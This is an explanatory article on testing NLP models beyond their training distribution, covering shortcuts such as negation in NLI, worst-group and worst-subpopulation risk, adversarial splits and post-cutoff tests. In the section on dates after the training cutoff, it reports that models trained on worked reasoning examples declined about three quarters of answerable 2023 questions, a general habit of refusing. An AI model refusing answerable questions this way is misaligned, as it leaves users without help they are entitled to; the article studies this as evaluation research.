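# Testing language models beyond their training distribution, and what the tests show about worst-case performance

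## What it means to test beyond the training data, and what a worst case is

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to read and write human language. Most of these programs are now models, large functions whose internal numbers are adjusted by training on examples. Researchers normally measure how good a model is with a held-out test. They collect examples, label each with the answer that counts as correct (the gold label), shuffle them, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. The test error is the share of test examples that the model gets wrong. Because the examples are shuffled before they are split, the test examples are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source, in the same way, as the training data.

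*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), a critique of how researchers study attacks on machine learning, calls test error the best unbiased estimate of a model's error rate on the distribution the test set was drawn from. But people also use models on other text. Text is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the training data or was selected in a different way, and models tend to score lower on it.

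A model may score lower on new data because the questions are harder, so a good comparison also tests people. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) does this for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers built new test sets from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Human scores on F1, a 100-point measure of overlap between the given and the correct answer, fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points respectively. Model scores fell substantially more than human scores on two of the three sets. Yang, Song and colleagues describe a similar gap for text classification in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (2023). More than 20 models had by then beaten the human baseline on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, but on GLUE-X, which tests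 across domains, the best model reached 74.6% against 80.1% for humans.

### Four tasks, and the shortcut in one of them

Most of the evidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) testing comes from a few tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. In sentiment classification, the model decides whether a text is positive, as "I like this movie" is. In question answering, it finds the answer in a passage, such as the date on which a bridge opened. In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. "The dog chased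 the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" do not, although they contain the same words.

In each task, a model can get the right answer for a bad reason. For example, if the passage contains only one date, a model can answer any "when" question without reading the rest. The model is then using a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the correct label in the training data but not in general.

The best-known case is negation in NLI, which arose from how researchers gathered the data. They showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type. A quick way to write a contradiction is to negate something, so for a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, a worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple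 word-counting classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, a large dataset with image captions as premises, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for guessing the most common label. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction.

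The existence of a shortcut does not prove that full models use it, so Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets by whether the premise-blind classifier had succeeded and ran three strong NLI models of the time on both parts. On SNLI, the best model scored 93.4% where the classifier had succeeded and 72.7% where it had failed. The overall held-out score of 86.5% hid this difference because the same crowd-working procedure produced the training and test hypotheses, so a shortcut that works in one works in the other. The individual examples are correct, but the mix of examples is at fault, which makes the problem awkward to repair. For instance, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

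These models are old, but the problem persists. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited the revised form of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of whether models repeat common falsehoods, which pairs each question with one true and one false answer. A classifier given only six surface features of an answer, without the question, picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negation words. Namjoo and colleagues reasonably caution that the questions concern misconceptions, so a negative answer is often appropriate. Negation itself also remains hard for models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeat the original answer in 37–71% of cases after a negation is added to the question, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what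 is *not* the capital of Spain.

### Distribution shift

A distribution here assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and gold label. Distribution shift occurs when the training data follow one distribution, *P*, and the test examples follow another, *Q*. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a change in which inputs occur, known as covariate shift, from a change in how often each label occurs. Under covariate shift, the rule that links an input to its gold label stays the same.

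Li and colleagues' survey brings together three lines of research that had developed separately. Work on domain shift tests a model on text from another genre or group of writers. Work on dataset bias builds tests in which a known or suspected shortcut fails. Work on adversarial robustness edits inputs until the model makes a mistake. The survey treats all three as covariate shift, and the remaining differences between them are practical.

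| Line of research | Where the test inputs come from | What the builder must know | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain shift | Existing text from another source | The domain | Same measure as the held-out test |
| Dataset bias | People or programs write or filter examples | Usually the shortcut | Same measure as the held-out test |
| Adversarial robustness | A program edits inputs | Something about the model, at least its answers | Share of inputs on which the attack succeeds, and number of queries |

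The unification depends on that fixed rule, and Li and colleagues warn that test builders sometimes break it. An automatic edit can change the right answer while the builder keeps the old gold label, so a model that gives the new right answer is marked wrong. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites a study of several editing techniques in which a significant portion of the edits either changed the label or left human raters in disagreement.

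### Average risk, worst-case risk and worst-variant risk

Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input and *y* for its gold label. Let the loss ℓ be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. What a held-out test estimates is the average risk, the expected share of errors on a single distribution:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

A worst case needs something to be worst over. The admissible set, written 𝒬 here, is the stated collection of input distributions that the claim covers. Worst-case risk is the highest expected error anywhere in it:

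$$R_{\mathcal{Q}}(f) = \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

"Sup" (supremum) means, roughly, the maximum. The distribution that reaches it is the adversarial input distribution for that model and that set.

Research on attacks mostly reports another quantity. Draw inputs from *P* as usual, but let an opponent replace each one with the worst of its admissible variants *N(x)*, for example all the sentences that differ from it by one synonym:

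$$R_{N}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls this the local adversarial risk; "worst-variant risk" is a plainer name. It is an average over ordinary inputs, using the worst nearby variant of each. It doesn't cover an opponent who ignores the starting sentence and writes a new one.

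For example, suppose a tester has 1,000 sentence pairs. The model is right on 98% of the 900 ordinary pairs and on 40% of the 100 pairs in which a negation word appears without a contradiction, for a total of 882 + 40 = 922 correct answers. Suppose also that for 150 of those 922 pairs, replacing a single word with a synonym can make the model answer incorrectly.

| Quantity | Admissible choice | Accuracy | Error |
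|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | None: the pairs as they stand | 92.2% | 7.8% |
| Worst-variant risk | One synonym changed in each pair | 77.2% | 22.8% |
| Worst-case risk over groups | Any mixture of the two groups | 40% | 60% |
| Worst-case risk over single inputs | Any one of the 1,000 pairs | 0% | 100% |

The third row needs explaining because a mixture of groups could be anything from all ordinary pairs to all negation pairs. If negation pairs make up a share *w* of the test, the expected error is 2% + 58% × *w*. That is 7.8% when *w* is a tenth, 31% when it is a half, and 60% when the test contains only negation pairs. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors on its groups, so it cannot exceed the largest group error. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to replace a search over infinitely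 many distributions with a comparison of a few groups.

They also tested a real case. They divided MultiNLI's sentence pairs into six groups, by gold label and by whether a negation word was present, and trained BERT, an early language model, in the standard way. Its test accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. Training accuracy did not reveal this gap, since it was at least 99.9% even for the worst group. The rarest group, entailment with negation, made up 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), which uses the same division, standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation words.

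### A worst-case claim has to name its set

All four rows of the table describe the same model, with errors from 7.8% to 100%. The last row is the least informative because any model with one known failure would have a worst-case error of 100% there. If the admissible set has no limits, it includes the distribution that contains only that failure. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* illustrates this with what it calls the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until one fails. Every defence it surveyed is open to this attack, since each had some reported error on its own test set.

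A worst-case claim is meaningful only if it specifies the set of test distributions it covers, and choosing that set takes judgement. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very general family of distributions leads to pessimistic models, built to withstand test distributions that would not occur in practice, so they use groups based on known shortcuts. Setting a minimum subpopulation size also narrows the set, as in calculations of performance on the hardest subpopulation above a given share of the data.

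A set that is too narrow misleads in the other direction. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* gives an example from image classification. The leading defence at the time for a dataset of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it with small changes to each pixel. The paper describes an attack that changed only the background, by any amount, and left the digit plainly readable. Accuracy fell to 0%. The defence did resist the small changes it was claimed to resist, but an attacker who ignored that limit would have beaten it every time.

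### Tests can refute robustness but cannot establish it

Suppose the set is settled. Any test whose distribution *Q* lies inside it obeys a simple inequality:

$$R_Q(f) \le R_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)$$

Worst-case risk is the highest error over all admissible distributions, so it is at least as high as the error on any one of them. Allowing for sampling error, a 30% error rate on an admissible test therefore refutes the claim that worst-case risk is below 10%. A 2% error rate does not confirm the claim, because the model may do worse on an admissible distribution that nobody tested.

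The same holds for automatic attacks, as Uesato and colleagues show. Any particular attack misses some bad variants, so the measured worst-variant risk is "biased downwards" from the true one. An imperfect search therefore errs towards making the model look safe, while a held-out test can err in either direction by luck. When they ran stronger searches against published defences for image classifiers, accuracy under one defence fell from 75% with the original attack to zero with the new one. The classifier still had all its old weaknesses, which the original attack had failed to find. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that covers every input in a given set, and so bounds the risk from above.

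The lower bound holds only if the test inputs belong to the set and the gold labels are right. Careless edits can violate either condition. Picking the worst of many small results can also overstate the error by chance. If a model's true error rate is 10% on each of 50 groups, and each group has 20 examples, the chance that at least one group shows 25% error or more is about nine in ten. Testing the suspicious group on fresh examples shows whether its error rate is really that high.

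### What it would mean to approximate an adversary

Researchers usually can't find the true worst case, so in practice they hope that some out-of-distribution (OOD) test comes close to the adversarial input distribution. People may mean different things by this, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for another.

They may mean that the test gives a similar error level. In the invented example, the worst mixture has 60% error. A collection of very long sentences on which the model also errs 60% of the time would match that level, but a developer who fixed all those errors would still have the negation problem.

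They may mean that the test contains the same failures. The original 1,000 pairs meet this standard. The model's error rate on them is 7.8%, far below 60%, but 60 of the 78 errors involve negation, so anyone who reads through the errors will find the weakness. This is the kind of closeness that matters to a developer who wants to fix the model.

Or they may mean that the test ranks models in the same order as their worst-case risks would. That is enough for choosing between two models, even if the test greatly underestimates the errors of both. But a test can also get the order wrong. Among the defences that Uesato and colleagues re-examined, PixelDefend had looked much better than adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), at 75% accuracy against 47%. A stronger search for errors pushed PixelDefend below 10% but did not lower the 47% figure for adversarial training. These defences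 were for image classifiers, but the same problem can arise with other kinds of model, because a weak test favours whichever model has more of the errors it misses.

Claims about the level of worst-case risk are the hardest to check because the true level is unknown. In practice, researchers compare a test's result with that of the strongest search they have, which also gives only a lower bound.

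### Who needs a worst-case claim

Many users don't need to know a model's worst-case performance. If a company sorts customer reviews and an occasional mistake does little harm, the average risk on the reviews it receives is the right measure. Li and colleagues list situations in which failures on rare and unnatural text do matter, including those where an error could be devastating, as in spaceflight or legal services, and those where a model is deployed so widely that nobody can foresee its inputs. Their example of wide deployment is Facebook's translation system, which once translated "good morning" in Arabic as "attack it". Police arrested the man who had posted the greeting.

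The remaining situation is an opponent with a motive, such as a spammer or someone trying to get false news past a filter. This person looks for a failure and uses it repeatedly rather than drawing inputs from *P*, which is close to the single-input row of the table. Training can create the same problem without a human opponent. When developers train one model to score well with another, the training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second misjudges.

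Defending a model against attackers can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the choice to defend it also depends on how often attackers appear. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* argues that designers should weigh errors on ordinary inputs against errors under attack according to the conditions they expect in use. In a comparison of image classifiers that the paper reproduces, the best defended model was worth the lost accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

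## Choosing test data from other sources, later dates and hard subsets

The easiest out-of-distribution test uses text that people have already labelled for another purpose. A tester who trained a sentiment classifier on product reviews can run it on film reviews or tweets and score it in the usual way. Choosing the text is harder, because a dataset may be nearly the same as the training data, or its labels may not match the ones the model was trained on.

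### Text from another source

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that researchers used to pick out-of-distribution test sets mostly by popularity. For their own benchmark, BOSS, they followed a fixed procedure instead. BOSS covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test sets from other sources.

For sentiment classification, they started with seven candidate datasets. The training set had to be large and varied and include neutral texts as well as positive and negative ones, so they chose Amazon reviews, which cover 29 kinds of product. To measure how closely each candidate resembled these reviews, they used a language model to turn every text into a list of numbers and compared the average list for each dataset. Then they trained T5-large, a language model small enough to retrain for each task, on the Amazon reviews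 and tested it on all the candidates.

| Dataset | Text | Similarity to Amazon (max. 100) | Model's score | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.9 | Training |
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 | None |
| DynaSent | Sentences, some written to fool a model | 57.3 | 47.4 | Test |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 | None |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 | None |
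| SST | Film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 | Test |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 | Test |

Yuan and colleagues allowed one dataset per source and preferred the one on which the model's performance dropped most, so they included SST and excluded IMDb. The table also shows that text similarity predicts errors poorly. IMDb is much less similar to the Amazon reviews than DynaSent is, but the model does far better on IMDb. DynaSent and Yelp have a similarity score of 89.0 with each other, yet the model scores 47.4 on DynaSent and 89.3 on Yelp.

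Scores on different datasets are also hard to compare. The model did better on DSC and IMDb than on held-out Amazon reviews, probably because those two sets have no neutral texts, which are the easiest to misclassify. A tester who saw only those two results might conclude that a change of source does not hurt the model's performance.

Scores drop just as much in the other tasks. In NLI, T5-large scored 89.4 on MultiNLI, which it was trained on, and 37.1 on a set that uses legal contracts as premises. In question answering, it scored 93.1 on SQuAD, 63.8 on questions about CNN articles and 37.5 on quiz questions paired with web search results.

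The researchers selected the BOSS test sets for producing large drops in performance, so these numbers don't predict how much a model's performance will drop in a new setting. BOSS is better understood as a small search for a worst case, where the admissible set is a list of existing datasets and the search keeps the worst few. The search used only one model, and another model might have done worst on a dataset that BOSS leaves out. Four of the fifteen test sets also contain examples that people or programs made to defeat a model, so an average over BOSS mixes the effects of a change of source with those of deliberate attack. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues reported that some older out-of-distribution splits no longer challenge models.

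Testers can avoid selecting on any model's errors by choosing texts for how they differ from existing data. Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues (2023) did this in *GENTLE* for tasks such as parsing sentences and finding which words refer to the same thing. An existing collection already covered 12 genres, including news, fiction and travel guides. They added the eight most different genres they could find: dictionary entries, esports commentary, legal documents, medical notes, poetry, mathematical proofs, course syllabuses and threat letters. They also had two people independently annotate part of the material to see how far humans agree.

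The new genres differ measurably from the old ones. In proofs and syllabuses, 24% of the words never occur in the older collection, compared with 5% in threat letters. In every task, systems trained on the 12 older genres did much worse on at least some of the new ones. However, the new set has only 26 documents, with as few as two in a genre, so a result for one genre may reflect a single text. Poetry, for example, appears to mention animals unusually often only because one of the five poems is "The Raven".

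### When nobody outside knows the training data

These tests all assume that the tester knows what the model was trained on. Developers of large language models (LLMs) gather training text from much of the public internet and rarely publish a full list of it. Yuan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested LLMs on BOSS. With a few Amazon reviews as examples in its prompt, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 87.8 on Amazon and 77.2 on DynaSent, a drop of about 11 points, compared with 44 for T5-large. The LLM may cope better with a change of source, or it may have seen DynaSent, a public dataset, in training. Yuan and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which, and the only shift they regard as confirmed for an LLM is a shift in time.

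"Out-of-distribution" still has an exact meaning for any stage of training whose data the tester controls. One such stage is the training of a probe, a small classifier that uses an LLM's internal numbers to predict whether the LLM's answer is right. The LLM's training data may be unknown, but the tester chooses every example used to train the probe. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes, keeping the amount of training data constant while making it less and less similar to the test data. They scored each probe on how well it singles out unreliable answers, where 1 is the best possible ranking and 0 is chance. The results below are for one simple type of probe on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model.

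| Training data for the probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 |
| A mixture of other datasets | 0.46 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 |

A method that needs no training, using only the probability the LLM assigned to its own answer, scored 0.57. The probe beats it on familiar data but does worse everywhere else. A second type of probe also scored 0.63 on familiar data but fell to 0.17 on the mixture, so the ordinary test could not show which probe would do better on unfamiliar data. The rows are ordered from what Stacey and colleagues consider the nearest training data to the most distant, but the lowest score is in the middle. They also surveyed earlier papers on such probes and found that 54% tested only one type of shift. A claim that a probe is robust out of distribution may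 therefore be based only on the mildest shift in the table.

### Checking for contamination

Contamination means that test examples, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A contaminated test is no longer out-of-distribution, and the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out.

A tester with access to the training text can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This search misses paraphrases and translations. It also flags some harmless matches, such as a news article that appears in the training text without the test's questions about it, so the tester has to check whether each match includes the answer.

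Outsiders have to judge contamination from the model's behaviour. They can give the model the first half of a test example and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If the developer makes probabilities available, they can also compare those the model assigns to the original wording and to new paraphrases. Completing a long, distinctive example word for word is strong evidence of contamination, but failing to do so is weak evidence that the test is clean, since a model can benefit from having seen an example without being able to recite it.

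Another check is to write new questions in the same way as the old ones and compare the model's scores on the two sets. A large drop on the new set suggests the model had memorised the old one, provided people do not find the new questions harder.

### Tests dated after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text it was trained on. Examples written after that date cannot have been in the training data, so testing on them is the cleanest option when the training data is unknown. Testers still have to use the cutoff from the latest stage of training, because developers often continue training after the main stage. They also have to check whether the model can look up newer material with a search tool, and whether the new questions repeat older ones.

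A bigger issue is whether later questions test a different skill or only different facts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used RealTimeQA, a collection of questions about recent news, to compare questions from 2023, within the models' training period, with questions from August to December 2025, after every model's cutoff. The open models tested had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and had to give the exact answer without a passage to read.

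Ordinary instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, got 6.3% of the 2023 questions right and 5.2% of the 2025 ones. This is weak evidence about distribution shift because the models also failed nearly all the older questions. Even a robust model should fail on later news if it has no information from after its training cutoff.

The refusals are more useful. A model should decline to answer questions about events it cannot know about. The instruction-tuned models declined 24.5% of the 2025 questions, and models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from a stronger model declined only 8.2%. Models trained directly on worked examples of reasoning declined 77.4%, but they also declined 73.6% of the 2023 questions, which Kini and colleagues reasonably treat as a general habit of refusing.

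To test a skill on later data, the tester has to supply the facts, for example by giving the model a new article and asking about its contents. Headline writing meets this condition because the model is given the first sentence of the article. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) trained headline-writing models on news from different years and tested them all on news from 2004. They scored the models with ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with the real headline. A model trained on news from 1999–2003 scored 0.208, and one trained on a similar amount of news from 1994–1998 scored 0.161. Copying the input sentence scored 0.110, so training on news five years older removed about half of the gain over copying.

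Part of the loss came from spelling. Newspapers had been moving from "U.S." to "US", and the model trained on older data kept writing "U.S." Few readers would mind, but the old spelling counts as a mismatch in the score. A tester who finds a drop over time should read some of the outputs before deciding that the model has become worse at the task.

### Splits that make test data unlike training data

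A tester with a single dataset can still create a shift by deciding which examples to hold out. The simplest way is to train on the shorter sentences and test on the longest tenth. Another is to hold out all sentences that contain one of the rarest words.

Søgaard and colleagues tested BERT on identifying a word from the model's numerical representation of a sentence. They measured error reduction, the share of a random guesser's errors that the model removes. If guessing is right 50% of the time and the model is right 90% of the time, the model removes 40 of the 50 points of error, for an error reduction of 0.8. BERT's error reduction was 0.520 on the usual test set, 0.339 with rare words held out for testing, and 0.232 with long sentences held out. It was 0.554 when they held out a random selection of lengths, so the difficulty came from length itself rather than from the lengths being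 absent from training.

Length and rarity are guesses about what will be hard. A more general approach is to choose the split that puts the test data as far as possible from the training data, which requires a distance between two collections of examples. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each collection as a pile of earth and ask how far, on average, one would have to carry the earth to turn the first pile into the second by the most economical route:

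$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma \in \Gamma(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\,[d(x,x')]$$

Here *d* is the distance between two examples, Γ(*P*, *Q*) contains every way of matching the examples in *P* with those in *Q*, and "inf" (infimum) is roughly the minimum.

For instance, take six sentences of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 words, and let *d* be the difference in length. If the three longest form the test set, a matching with the smallest average difference pairs 5 with 20, 10 with 25 and 15 with 30, so the distance is 15. If every second sentence goes into the test set, the matching pairs 5 with 10, 15 with 20 and 25 with 30, so the distance is 5. In practice, *d* compares many features of a text at once.

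Nobody knows an efficient way to find the split with the greatest distance between training and test data in a large dataset, so Søgaard and colleagues approximated it. They picked an example at random, took its nearest neighbours as the test set and trained on everything else, which left no training examples in the region being tested. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. Such splits are called adversarial splits.

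### Do adversarial splits predict performance on new data?

On seven tasks, Søgaard and colleagues compared several ways of splitting a dataset into training and test data with testing on new samples. The new samples were text that a user would expect the model to handle. For part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, verb and so on), the model learned from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the new sample came from the Xinhua news agency. For emoji prediction, the new sample was tweets from the day after the training data ended.

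The Xinhua articles were not wildly different from the original *Wall Street Journal* collection. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with 69% accuracy, compared with 64% for two parts of the original collection.

| Task | Random split | Long sentences | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
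| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Judging translation quality (error: lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples in all seven tasks. Tests on long sentences did so in five, and adversarial splits in four (tagging, swapped words, news classification and translation quality). Adversarial splits still gave the closest estimates overall, with a mean squared difference from the new samples of 0.011, compared with 0.015 for long sentences and 0.030 for random splits. The swapped-words task accounts for more than half of each figure, but the ranking is the same without it.

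Ordinary new text can be harder than the adversarial splits that Søgaard and colleagues describe as worst-case splits. Their procedure selects test examples that are far from the training data, but the model may still get those examples right. It also averages five splits instead of keeping the hardest, and it can only rearrange sentences that are already in the dataset. The researchers acknowledge that differences between annotators may explain some of the result for tagging, but they say this doesn't apply to the other tasks.

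Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, made the opposite recommendation. They studied morphological segmentation, the splitting of a word into its meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages. Ten of the languages are indigenous or endangered, and the datasets ranged from 595 words for Hupa to 10,040 for Zulu. They set aside between 10% and 50% of each dataset as a new test sample. They divided the remaining words 9 to 1 into training and held-out data, either at random or in a way that increased the Wasserstein distance between the two. They then checked how well the held-out score predicted the score on the new sample.

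With new samples drawn at random, random splits predicted almost perfectly and adversarial splits were too pessimistic. However, Liu and Dorr repeated the experiment with new samples that they had themselves chosen adversarially, and the result changed. These are the F1 scores for the best of their four models, averaged over languages:

| How they drew the new sample | How they split the rest | Held-out score | New-sample score |
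|---|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| At random | Adversarially | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Adversarially | At random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adversarially | Adversarially | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The other three models show the same pattern. Across all four, the average gap between held-out scores and scores on adversarial new samples was 0.15 for random splits and 0.09 for adversarial splits.

This explains much of the disagreement. Two random parts of the same dataset will resemble each other, so the result in the first row is close to statistically guaranteed. Søgaard and colleagues' new samples came from other publishers, other books or later dates. Liu and Dorr say they would ideally have used data from other domains too, but none existed for these languages. In the last two rows, where the new words are unlike the old ones, Liu and Dorr's results agree with the earlier study that random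 splits greatly overestimate performance and that adversarial splits still overestimate it, but by less.

The task probably matters too. Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation*, found that the number of word parts shared by the training and test data was one of the two main influences on a segmentation model's score. An adversarial split in this task separates the data by word parts, so it removes the overlap the model depends on most. New words from the same language would normally share many of their parts with the training data.

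Adversarial splits also have a drawback, because they keep a whole region of the data out of training. Models trained on random splits did better on the new samples in both halves of the table. Liu and Dorr also found that random splits preserved the ranking of the four models slightly more often than adversarial splits did, in 91.5% of comparisons against 90.3% when the new samples were random, and in 78.7% against 75.8% when they were adversarial. They do not extend their advice to other tasks.

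The choice of test data depends on the text the model will be used on. A random split is enough if that text will be like the training data. Otherwise, several independent test sets are best, as Søgaard and colleagues recommend. Their second choice is several deliberately biased splits.

### The worst group in an existing test set

A model can do well on a test set on average but badly on part of it. If testers can identify the parts they suspect, they divide the examples into groups, compute the accuracy in each and report the lowest, which is called worst-group accuracy. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 65.7% on the six MultiNLI groups used by Sagawa and colleagues.

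The main practical problem is that some groups are small. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, applies the same six groups to MultiNLI's standard development set. After ordinary training, BERT scored 62.1% in the worst group and its successor RoBERTa scored 71.3%. That group, neutral pairs with a negation word, has only 87 examples, so the nine-point difference equals about eight examples. If we treat the 87 as a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for BERT's score runs from roughly 52% to 72%. *UNMASK* averages its results over three training runs, but this does not increase the number of test examples.

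A low score may also mean that the group is hard for any model. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of models that make predictions about patients, notes that the best achievable score can differ between groups, so the group with the lowest score is not always the one that a model serves worst. One way to check is to test whether a different model, or the same model trained differently, scores higher on that group.

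Sagawa and colleagues provide such a check for the negation groups. They trained BERT to reduce its error in whichever group currently had the highest loss, and stopped early to keep it from memorising the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training stopped equally early, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. At least 11.7 points of the shortfall therefore did not come from hard or ambiguous sentences.

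### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Testers often can't name the groups in advance. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors vary much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. With a dozen attributes, there are too many combinations to list, and most contain hardly any examples.

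Their alternative is to fix only the minimum size of the group. A subpopulation *Q* is admissible if it makes up at least a share α of the data distribution *P*, with some other distribution *Q′* making up the rest:

$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \{\,Q : P = aQ + (1-a)Q' \ \text{for some } a \ge \alpha\,\}$$

The worst-case risk over this set is the average expected error on the share α of examples where expected error is highest. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance for the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes.

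Suppose that a model has 5% test error, which is 50 mistakes in 1,000 examples, and that any set of examples counts as a subpopulation. The worst 20% of the data has 200 examples. It can include all 50 mistakes, for an error of 25%. The worst 10% has 50 mistakes in 100 examples, or 50%, and the worst 5% consists of nothing but mistakes. In general, for a test error ε, the result is

$$\min(1,\ \varepsilon/\alpha)$$

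This shows how high the error on a subpopulation can be when the average error is low, but the formula uses only the average error and the chosen subpopulation size. Two models with 5% error get the same result, even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other fails on every sentence with a negation. To learn more about a model than its average error, the tester has to restrict what counts as a subpopulation.

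Li, Namkoong and Xia do this by choosing a set of attributes, such as text length or the writer's age, and treating examples with the same attributes alike. A subpopulation can then favour long texts, but not only the long texts that the model got wrong. The previous section's invented test of 1,000 sentence pairs shows the difference. The model had 2% error on 900 ordinary pairs and 60% on 100 pairs with a negation word, or 7.8% overall.

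| Smallest admissible share | Worst error, any set of pairs | Worst error, negation as the only attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 31% |
| 10% | 78% | 60% |
| 5% | 100% | 60% |

In the last column, the worst fifth of the data consists of all the negation pairs and an equal number of ordinary pairs. The worst tenth contains only negation pairs, so making the subpopulation any smaller has no effect.

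The tester still has to choose α. Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest using the size of a real group that matters. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5%, so an α of 5% covers that group and every other of similar size. The tester can also set a maximum acceptable error and find how small a subpopulation can be before its error exceeds that maximum. With negation as the attribute and a maximum error of 25%, the invented model meets the limit for every subpopulation larger than about a quarter of the data. Li, Namkoong and Xia call this threshold size a certificate of robustness, but it is a statistical estimate about groups and doesn't prove anything about individual inputs.

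### Estimating the worst subpopulation

With one yes-or-no attribute, the tester can do the calculation by counting. With several attributes, or a continuous one such as length, the tester sees only whether the model was right on each example, not the expected error for that exact combination of attributes. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore split the test set in two. They train a second model on one part to predict the first model's error from the attributes, then use its predictions on the other part to find the share α of examples with the highest expected error.

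Averaging the second model's predictions for that group would carry over any mistakes in them, so the method adds a correction based on the difference between the observed and predicted errors in the group. In effect, it uses the predictions to choose the group and the observed errors to measure how bad performance on it is. If the second model chooses the wrong group, the estimate will tend to be too low, much as a weak attack underestimates worst-variant risk.

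Topics are a natural attribute for text. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren and colleagues used a program to sort training text into topics, then trained the language model to do well on the worst mixture of topics above a minimum size. Reweighting whole topics prevents the worst case from being a handful of odd sentences, but it will hardly reveal a weakness that occurs across topics, as trouble with negation probably does.

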